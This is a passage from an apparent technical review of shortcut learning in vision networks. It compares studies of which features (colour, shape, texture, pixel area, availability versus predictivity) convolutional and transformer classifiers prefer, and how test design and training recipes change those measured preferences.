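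We therefore need to know each score's formula before we can compare studies. The scores also describe a feature only relative to a particular competing feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition of a shortcut, a feature that works on the training data but misleads elsewhere. Whether a feature is a shortcut relative to another feature, for a given network, depends on the network's performance on conflicting samples.

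### The order of cues in three architectures

Scimeca and colleagues applied their test to DSprites, a dataset of small images of simple shapes on a black background, after adding colours to it. Colour, shape, scale and orientation each took three values, and each predicted the class perfectly. The researchers trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starts. One was a feed-forward network, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. The other two were ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer.

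All three networks preferred colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33% on the other cues, which is what a network using only colour would score. The ResNet-20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Colour may have hidden how the other two networks rank the remaining cues. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of predictive cues, scale ranked first.

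On UTKFace, a collection of photographs of faces, the researchers used two values per cue. All three networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, though no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so the networks probably also used unlabelled features, which a conflict test cannot rank because it compares only the features that researchers choose to vary.

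To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so they estimated it by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The full-sized ResNet-20 preferred the cues in the same order.

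They argue from how common different solutions are in the space of possible weights. According to earlier theory, the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ is at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, for constants $a > 0$ and $b$. Simple functions would then fill far more of this space than complex ones, and training would be more likely to end in a solution that uses colour than in one that uses orientation. To test this, they took ResNet-20s that already relied on a given cue, shifted the weights by a random amount, and retrained the networks on images where all cues agreed. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started near other solutions drifted towards colour.

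Complexity and preference do not match perfectly. Shape solutions survived larger shifts than scale solutions, but the ResNet-20 preferred scale. Scimeca and colleagues also measured complexity with ResNets, so their parameter counts show only how simple each cue is for a ResNet. A transformer might need a different number of parameters for each cue, and the order of the cues from simplest to most complex might also differ.

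### What an untrained network already makes easy

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that how easily a feature can be decoded from an untrained network predicts whether the network will prefer it after training. They made 100,000 images, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then trained a single linear layer to decode each feature from the activations of an untrained AlexNet and an untrained ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The linear layer decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

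After the networks were trained on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both architectures. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than before training. In AlexNet, for instance, training on colour and shape together made shape less decodable in two of the three layers examined, although shape predicted every label.

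These image experiments measure how easily a linear decoder can extract a feature, which is better evidence that a network represents the feature than that it uses it. It would take a conflict test to show that the networks also decide by colour.

Hermann and Lampinen tested the outputs in a second experiment, which used lists of 32 binary digits instead of images. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which is true when two digits differ. Neither digit alone helps predict the answer, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy one from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its use of each feature on test data where the other was uninformative. The network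 preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, less often than the hard one.

Easy features also led to more similar networks. Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of networks by which images produce similar activations and which produce different ones. Two networks trained separately to classify shape had a similarity of 0.624, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For two networks trained to classify texture, the harder task, it was 0.408. This suggests that easy features are more likely to be model-agnostic, at least in the sense that different networks represent them similarly. But an easy feature can dominate the similarity score even when a network also represents a hard one, as Hermann and Lampinen point out, so a high score does not show that two networks represent all the same features.

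### How strong is the preference for simple features?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity from the data alone, by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best use of the feature. If all negative examples have low values of a feature and all positive examples have high values, a single threshold separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, which Shah and colleagues call a 5-slab, separating them takes four thresholds. The 5-slab predicts the label equally well but is less simple.

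Their test of reliance, which doesn't need conflict images, shuffles one feature among the test examples so that it no longer predicts the label. If accuracy in a two-class task falls to 50%, the network relied on that feature alone, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network didn't use it.

Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Class −1 paired a zero with a car, and class 1 paired a one with a truck. They trained four convolutional networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 50,000 of these combined images. All four reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not change the distribution of the networks' scores. The photographs were also learnable, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

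Networks could also prefer the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In one artificial dataset, a noisy linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several 7-slab features each allowed 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, accuracy rose to 100% for networks of the same sizes trained on the same number of examples.

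This result is hard to reconcile with the multi-view account of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which random starting weights determine whether a network learns wheels or headlights, and an ensemble recovers both. Shah and colleagues also trained ensembles, but these still didn't use the complex features. Both results can be right if the views in the multi-view account are about equally easy to learn, so that small differences in the starting weights determine which one a network learns. When one feature is much easier to learn than the other, every network learns the easier one, whatever its starting weights.

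*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the task with digits and photographs, and complicates the claim that networks learn nothing about the photographs. It takes the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the trained networks as their most important features. By this measure, the networks generally do respond to the CIFAR half. A network might represent the photograph without letting it affect the label, in which case the spectral analysis would detect features that Shah and colleagues missed because they measured only what the network uses.

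The test data also limit the evidence for simplicity bias, because features in photographs are rarely as separate as a digit and a car in different halves of a test image. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that this evidence comes from semi-synthetic datasets because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

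### Size and noise

"Simple" can mean many things, some of them hard to measure in an image. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested properties they could set directly, starting with the number of pixels.

Wolff and Wolff drew ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours, each colour shown as a filled circle. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair became a class whose images show both features on a black background. They divided the 45 classes into nine datasets of five, so that every feature appears exactly once in each dataset. One class might contain a plus sign and a wavy texture, and another a blue circle and a triangle. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tested it on all 45 pairs. If a test image contains the plus sign and the blue circle, its two features come from different classes,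 and the output shows which one prevails. A feature's preference score is the number of times the network output that feature's class, divided by the number of test images that contained the feature. They averaged the results over five training runs.

Features that covered more pixels had higher scores, whether they were shapes, textures or colours. To check that size was responsible, the researchers made the three largest features the smallest and vice versa, and the order of preference reversed.

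They then held size constant and varied three other properties of the blue circle:

| Change to the blue circle | Effect on preference |
|---|---|
| its hue varies more from image to image | falls |
| its hue moves closer to that of the green circle | falls for both circles |
| it is missing from more of its class's training images | falls |

Each effect was close to linear. For the shift from blue towards green, the correlations with preference were −0.89 and −0.92 for the two circles. Wolff and Wolff summarise the results with the formula preference = signal (in pixels) − noise. They assign no weights or units to the kinds of noise, so the formula gives the direction of each effect but cannot yet predict a score.

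Wolff and Wolff also conclude that the network has no preference among colour, shape and texture as such, and they extend this reasoning to the texture preference that others had reported in networks trained on ImageNet. Scimeca and colleagues and Hermann and Lampinen, however, found that networks preferred colour. The layout of the images may explain the difference. In both of those studies, a single object has a colour and a shape. Every pixel of a red square carries evidence of its colour, while its outline distinguishes it from a circle of the same size. Wolff and Wolff used separate objects for the two features and controlled their sizes. The other networks may therefore have preferred colour because more pixels carried evidence of it.

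### Separating availability from predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's availability, or how easy it is to find, from its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the class. A feature that covers more pixels, for example, is more available but no more predictive. They built datasets in which they could vary the two independently.

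Each example starts as two numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with its own $\mu$. The sign of the number is the feature's best guess at the class, so a larger $\mu$ means higher predictivity. With $\mu = 1.28$ the guess is right 90% of the time, and with $\mu = 1.04$ it is right 85% of the time. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

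$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the availability. If we double $\alpha_s$, the shortcut feature takes up twice as much of the input's range, but its sign is right exactly as often as before.

It is reasonable for a network to rely somewhat on the shortcut feature, because that feature predicts the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of the shortcut feature $z_s$ and the core feature $z_c$, and scored reliance from −1 (uses only the core feature) to 1 (uses only the shortcut). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score. If a network scores 0.4 and the best classifier scores −0.1, the bias is 0.5.

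When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, than in networks with only linear units.

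Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with images when they trained a ResNet-18 on drawings of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. As they enlarged the circle, the network relied on it more. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive than the square.

They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The bird indicated the correct class 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell on images where the bird and background indicated different classes, much further than it would have for the best statistical classifier. Larger birds, missing patches of background and grey backgrounds improved accuracy on these images. These features came from photographs, but the researchers still controlled how they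 were combined.

### Why would gradient training favour available features?

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the bias. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks it hardly changes during training, so one can calculate how learning proceeds. The kernel splits into patterns over the data, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the error that remains on a pattern after training time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. If one pattern has three times the eigenvalue of another, about 22% of the second pattern's error remains when the first's has fallen to 1%.

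For two features with availabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class centres $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the trained network is to a change in the availability of each. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network with a hidden layer of ReLUs, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2 .$$

When two features are equally predictive, the more available one therefore always has the advantage. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, the less predictive feature needs about 1.24 times the availability of the other (1.28/1.04) to offset the difference.

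The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in real networks. It assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and requires the examples of each class to lie close together. With so little spread, both features would be almost perfectly predictive, so the 1.24 only illustrates how the two quantities trade off. The difference between the sensitivities also first appears in the ninth derivative.

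Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small spread, which they consider risky because real data are scattered. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, some large and some small. In the large clusters the shortcut feature agrees with the label, and in the small ones it conflicts with it. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the influence of a cluster's direction on the trained network is

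$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{V+\pi_k},$$

up to its sign, where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ the average variance within clusters. With no variance, every direction has an influence of 1. With $V = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.31 and one with 5% has 0.05, more than six times less. So even a linear network leans towards the feature that dominates the training set.

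This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. The formula gives the weights of the best linear fit to the data, and Hermann and colleagues count a preference as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the best classifier's. Lim and colleagues show that the composition of the data can produce a strong preference even without any effect from availability.

They also proposed measuring availability in a real network by how closely a labelling of the images aligns with the leading patterns of the network's kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels were more available than the true ones. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the measure did not independently predict its preference. A clearer test used a patch in the corner of MNIST digits. As the patch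 grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, its availability rose in a two-layer network.

The claim that networks prefer available features is circular unless researchers measure availability without reference to which features the networks come to prefer. Pixel counts, counts of linear pieces and decodability before training all meet this requirement. A pixel count depends only on the image, but decodability and the kernel also depend on the network, so the same feature can be more available to one network than to another.

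### Does the order change with the network?

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional and transformer-like networks on the same conflicts between texture and shape. In a task with four shapes and four textures, both types of network preferred texture when it was highly predictive. On conflict images, a small convolutional network chose the texture's class 87.9% of the time, and a small vision transformer did so 93.7% of the time.

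After pretraining on handwritten digits drawn in perfectly predictive textures, a convolutional network classified 90.1% of images by texture and 3.2% by digit when the two indicated different classes. A network that uses attention over image patches classified 40.1% by texture and 48.0% by digit. Their training data favoured texture equally, so the difference in preference comes from the networks.

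| Study | Networks compared | Preference | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | AlexNet, ResNet-50 | colour, shape, texture (by decodability) | yes |
| Shah and colleagues | four convolutional networks | digit over vehicle | yes |
| Scimeca and colleagues, simple shapes | feed-forward, ResNet-20, ViT | colour first | for first place; lower ranks show only in ResNet-20 |
| Scimeca and colleagues, faces | the same three | ethnicity, gender, age | yes |
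| Park and colleagues, four shapes | convolutional, transformer | texture over shape | yes |
| Park and colleagues, digits | convolutional, patch attention | texture over digit in the first only | no |

When very different networks prefer features in the same order, the simplest explanation is that the preference comes from the data and from something the networks share, such as gradient training. Scimeca and colleagues' argument that simple solutions are abundant would also fit, though it concerns the space of weights more than the path training takes through it. The evidence is thinner than it looks, because the first two rows compare only convolutional networks. However, Shah and colleagues found the same reliance on the simplest feature in fully connected and recurrent networks on their artificial data. Wolff and Wolff used a single architecture, as did Hermann and colleagues in their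 main image experiments, so the effect of pixel count on transformers is still unknown.

Networks that prefer the same feature can also differ in how much they use other features. On the simple shapes, all three networks preferred colour, but the ResNet-20 also used scale and shape to some extent, while the feed-forward network and the transformer relied on colour almost completely. Colour is therefore model-agnostic among these three networks, while the use of shape when colour is also present is specific to the ResNet-20.

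Paren (2026) examined where such differences might come from in *Sometimes less is more*, using binary data instead of images. Each feature is the parity of certain digits (whether an even or odd number of them equal 1). The label depends on this parity, and the network has to learn which digits count. More digits make a feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. When only one feature was present, transformers tolerated label errors better than ordinary multilayer networks but had more trouble with features that involved many digits. If this carries over to images, a feature that is hard to extract but highly predictive would more likely be specific to the non-transformers.

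The two designs were more alike when features competed directly. Paren combined an eight-digit feature of predictivity 0.85 with a second feature whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, both designs always learned to use the better feature. The networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment may therefore have preferred the easy feature partly because they had only 256 examples. More data is not always enough, though, since the networks of Shah and colleagues had enough examples to learn the complex features and still did not use them. Paren's comparison is also limited because the transformers had different training settings and about 35 times as many parameters as the other networks at the same width setting.

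Preference can change even when a network's features do not. Park and colleagues trained only linear classifiers on seven fixed representations of CIFAR-10 images overlaid with textures. Six of the representations came from networks, and the seventh was the raw pixels. When texture matched the class 10% of the time during training, chance level for ten classes, the classifiers classified 4.9% of conflict images by texture. When it always matched, that figure was 85.5%. The representations were the same in both conditions, so the change came only from the weights on them.

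A preference could also disappear quickly in networks trained from start to finish. Two convolutional networks that had first trained with uninformative textures classified an average of 6.8% of conflict images by texture. That average rose to 82.7% after one further pass through data in which texture was highly predictive, and to 100% after 48 passes. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different preferences because their most recent training data differed.

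The researchers in these experiments know the features in advance, so they can also check which ones an attack disturbs. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. For DenseNet-121 on the digit-and-photograph task, 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit, the half that the network uses. On their artificial data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all produced essentially the same perturbation, which targeted the simplest feature. They propose that universal perturbations transfer because the same features are simple for different networks. In their data, every network relies almost entirely on one feature, which makes their perturbations much more likely to agree than those of networks that combine many features with different weights.

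## Do ImageNet classifiers prefer the same features as one another?

ImageNet's photographs lack the controlled features of synthetic data, so researchers have to alter the photographs to find out which features a classifier prefers. Different alterations have led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

### The texture-shape conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started the debate with a conflict test for natural images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture pictures were typically close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and pictures filled with bottles for the bottle category. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified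 correctly. A style-transfer algorithm redrew the objects with textures from other categories, producing 1,280 test images. One such image was a cat with elephant skin, which a ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}} .$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images the network assigns to the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number it assigns to the texture's category. Answers that match neither do not count. Published scores can also differ in how they combine results across categories. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses this formula but reports the median of the categories' scores.

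All four networks preferred texture to shape. Shape bias was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, compared with 95.9% for people who saw the same images for 300 milliseconds. The preference for texture is therefore model-agnostic among these four networks, but its strength varies, and AlexNet's shape bias was not far from 50%, which would mean no preference.

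Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new textures do not predict the label, so the network has to use other features. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Changing the training images shifted this architecture's shape bias by 59 points, compared with a range of 26 points across the four architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet.

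They also tested networks that use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When they trained and tested the same design on stylized images, the figure was 10.0%. Small local patterns are highly predictive in ImageNet, so training on it encourages any network to use them.

### How the images and the formula affect the score

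Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff had linked preference to the number of pixels in synthetic experiments, and they suspected that this larger area favours texture. They painted the background white in the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues and tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

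| Test images | Shape bias | Answers that match shape or texture | All images labelled by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| white background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| white background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| white background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

The network was the same throughout, so the images alone caused the shift from texture to shape. Shrinking the object favours shape further because halving its width and height halves the length of its outline but reduces its textured area to a quarter.

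Geirhos and colleagues had also tested texture-filled silhouettes without textured backgrounds, and the networks still preferred texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) masked the backgrounds and tested 86 networks, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy. Masking consistently raised shape bias, by about as much as stylized training raises it on the original images.

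The last two rows of the table also show a problem with the formula. When the object shrinks from 50% to 25% size, the network labels fewer images by shape, yet shape bias rises slightly because texture answers fall proportionally more, from 7% of all images to under 5%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the ratio for this reason in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that labels 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has the same shape bias as one that labels 80% and 20%, although it recognises both far less often.

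The measured preference depends on the list of permitted answers too. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all the classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When the networks could choose only among the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the matches would be 16% with all the classes and 40% with the test's categories. People also found some of the images hard, especially the textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

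Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the conflict test with 6,000 images, each isolating one kind of feature as far as possible. Half come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half from ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The researchers find the correct class's rank $r$ in the network's ordering of all classes and score each image $1/r$. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Its texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the conflict test.

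That figure does not rule out a preference, in the sense used so far, in a ResNet-50, because no image in the new test contains two competing features. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well on their own and still classify by texture whenever they conflict.

### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

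They tested 20 people and a dozen networks. One ResNet-50 had a standard training recipe with basic augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training photographs). Another had a modern recipe with stronger augmentation, more regularisation and longer training. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, and the CLIP network is a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. The table shows what fraction of its original accuracy each one kept.

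| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

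The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weak and almost three quarters when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

Comparisons between the columns are not fully reliable, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, whereas the filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter would probably have reduced accuracy more. They also used easy photographs, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Texture mattered more on this larger set than on the selected photographs, although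 local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes.

The two sides also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, as in the picture filled with bottles, whereas Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks, wherever these are in the image, might therefore prefer texture in the conflict test and rely on local shape in the removal test.

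### Preference and reliance are different quantities

Defenders of the conflict test can reply that removing a feature does not measure preference. Suppose a network gives a class 2 points for its texture and 1 point for its shape. For an ordinary cat, "cat" scores 3 points. It scores 1 without the fur and 2 without the outline, while every other class scores 0, so removing either feature does not reduce accuracy. But for a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 2 points and "cat" gets 1, so the network outputs "elephant", which shows that it prefers texture even though it can recognize an ordinary cat without it.

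Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that one feature may override another in a conflict because it is more salient, and that a network may depend heavily on a feature that would be overridden. Their results are good evidence that ResNet-50 can still classify images with much less texture than ImageNet photographs contain, but they do not show that it would classify by shape when shape and texture conflict.

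The masking experiment is a more direct challenge, because it measures preference with the original formula and gets the opposite result. It suggests that whether a ResNet-50 prefers shape or texture depends on how much of each the image contains. This is less of a problem when comparing networks, as long as they all see the same images.

### Architecture and training recipe

In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet (VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet). They weakened colour, texture, edges or layout in images from 100 classes. On average, the four networks were similar in how much they depended on these features, and texture and layout mattered more than colour and edges. This fits the shared direction of preference that Geirhos and colleagues found. However, the most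 important feature varied between classes, and networks with similar averages can still depend on different features in the same image.

Dai and colleagues then trained ResNets and DenseNets to distinguish pigs from three other animals. Weakening the pigs' texture hurt classification more when the other animals were hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions than when they were cats, dogs and lions, which are hairy like pigs. In both architectures, the importance of the pigs' texture depended on which animals they were being distinguished from.

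Changing the training recipe can matter more than changing the architecture. Burgert and colleagues found that the modern recipe raised ResNet-50's score under disrupted local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%, only 1.8 points below the ViT's. Comparing only the standard ResNet-50 with the ViT would therefore exaggerate how much less transformers depend on local shape than convolutional networks do.

The modern recipe may have had an unfair advantage in this test because, as Burgert and colleagues point out, some recent augmentations resemble the test's alterations. Cutout, for instance, blanks out part of a training image, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces. The recipe also does not explain every result. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional designs, scored only 24.0% and 21.7% under disrupted local shape. They had their own training recipes, so either their designs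 or their training could explain the low scores.

Kim and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and compared 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. In their own test, four groups of methods increased the preference for shape:

- mixing or partly masking training images
- distorting texture
- training on images with conflicting features, with the shape's class as the correct answer
- contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered versions of an image similarly

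In the original conflict test, only the first two of these made a significant difference. Kim and colleagues consider their test more accurate partly because its results match what they expected of each method. That is weak support, since the tests are partly meant to find out how training affects preference. Still, both tests show that networks with the same architecture can have different preferences.

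The features a network depends on also vary with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues applied one basic recipe to ResNet-50s for everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. The aerial-image networks depended more on texture than the other two groups did, and the medical-image networks depended more on colour.

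If shared preferences help attacks transfer, attacks made on a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe should transfer better to a ViT than attacks made on one trained with a standard recipe. None of these studies ran attacks, so they did not test this prediction.

### Training objective

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which local texture cannot help. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. A network passes only if it recognises both animals. With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

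| Network | Training | Pairs recognised, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 (16.7%) |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised, with labels | 17 (23.6%) |
| DINOv2-B/14 | self-supervised, without labels | 44 (61.1%) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | matching images with text | 56 (77.8%) |

The supervised ViT and SigLIP share a basic design and have similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% and 75.0%. Moving from ResNet-50 to the supervised ViT adds 5 pairs, while moving from that ViT to SigLIP adds 39. The training objective may explain only part of the larger increase. SigLIP was also trained on different images, which may have included more pictures like the painted animals in the test. It classified images by comparing them with category names, whereas the supervised ViT used a classifier trained on labels.

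Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in the middle layers of DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches at most two steps away, but barely changed when it could do so only with more distant patches. Self-attention makes long-range comparisons possible in both DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, but the supervised ViT depended on them less.

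The anagram score measures an ability, while shape bias measures a preference. Stylized training greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. In a ResNet-50 with stylized training, the parts of the image that most influenced the answer were often small, textured fragments. Two networks with the same shape bias may therefore respond to quite different features of an object's shape. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the anagram score.

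Networks trained with different objectives also differ when the task is to find an object rather than name it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 25 pretrained transformers, training a linear probe on each one's activations to decide whether a patch belongs to the main object or the background. The probes were trained on natural photographs and tested on versions that kept the outlines but had random textures or colours.

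With random textures, the probe generally lost more accuracy on networks trained for object recognition than on those trained to reconstruct hidden patches or match images with text. For the large BEiT-3, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images and text before further training on labels, the probe's accuracy was 98.1% on natural photographs and 98.6% with random textures. For the smaller FlexiViT, which learned from labels, the probe's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 85.8%. Guessing from a patch's position alone was right 79.8% of the time.

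DeiT-III was an exception. Its smaller version learned to recognise objects but still reached 94.0% with random textures, compared with 89.8% for AugReg, a ViT of the same size trained with the same general objective but a different recipe. Networks with the same objective can therefore differ in how much they depend on texture. However, like Hermann and Lampinen's decoders, the probes measure what a network represents, not what it uses to choose a label. The study also included no convolutional networks to compare with the transformers.

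### Agreement on photographs and disagreement on artificial textures

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger contrast between architectures. It compares VGG-19, a convolutional network, with the transformers CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT (which was trained to generate images). The images were photographs of objects, photographs of textures, and artificial textures that three algorithms derived from those photographs, with 5,640 images in each set.

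To compare networks A and B, they found each image's nearest neighbour according to A's activations and looked up how B ranks that neighbour. The information imbalance is

$$\frac{2}{N} \times \text{average rank in B},$$

where $N$ is the number of images. If the networks group images in the same way, the average rank is close to 1 and the imbalance close to 0. If their groupings are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance about 1. De Paolis and colleagues average the two directions and subtract the result from 1, so that a high score means close agreement. With 5,640 images, a score of 0.75 corresponds to an average rank of about 705.

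The three transformers agreed closely on every set of images except random noise. The best-matching layers of VGG-19 and the transformers had agreement scores of about 0.75 on photographs of objects and 0.5 on photographs of textures, but agreed only weakly on the artificial textures. The transformers agreed despite having different training objectives, so de Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture is the main cause.

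That conclusion is uncertain because VGG-19 was the only convolutional network of the four. It was also the only one trained to predict class labels, and the training images differed too. DINOv2, for example, was trained on 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as ImageNet has. A convolutional network trained like DINOv2 might agree more closely with the transformers.

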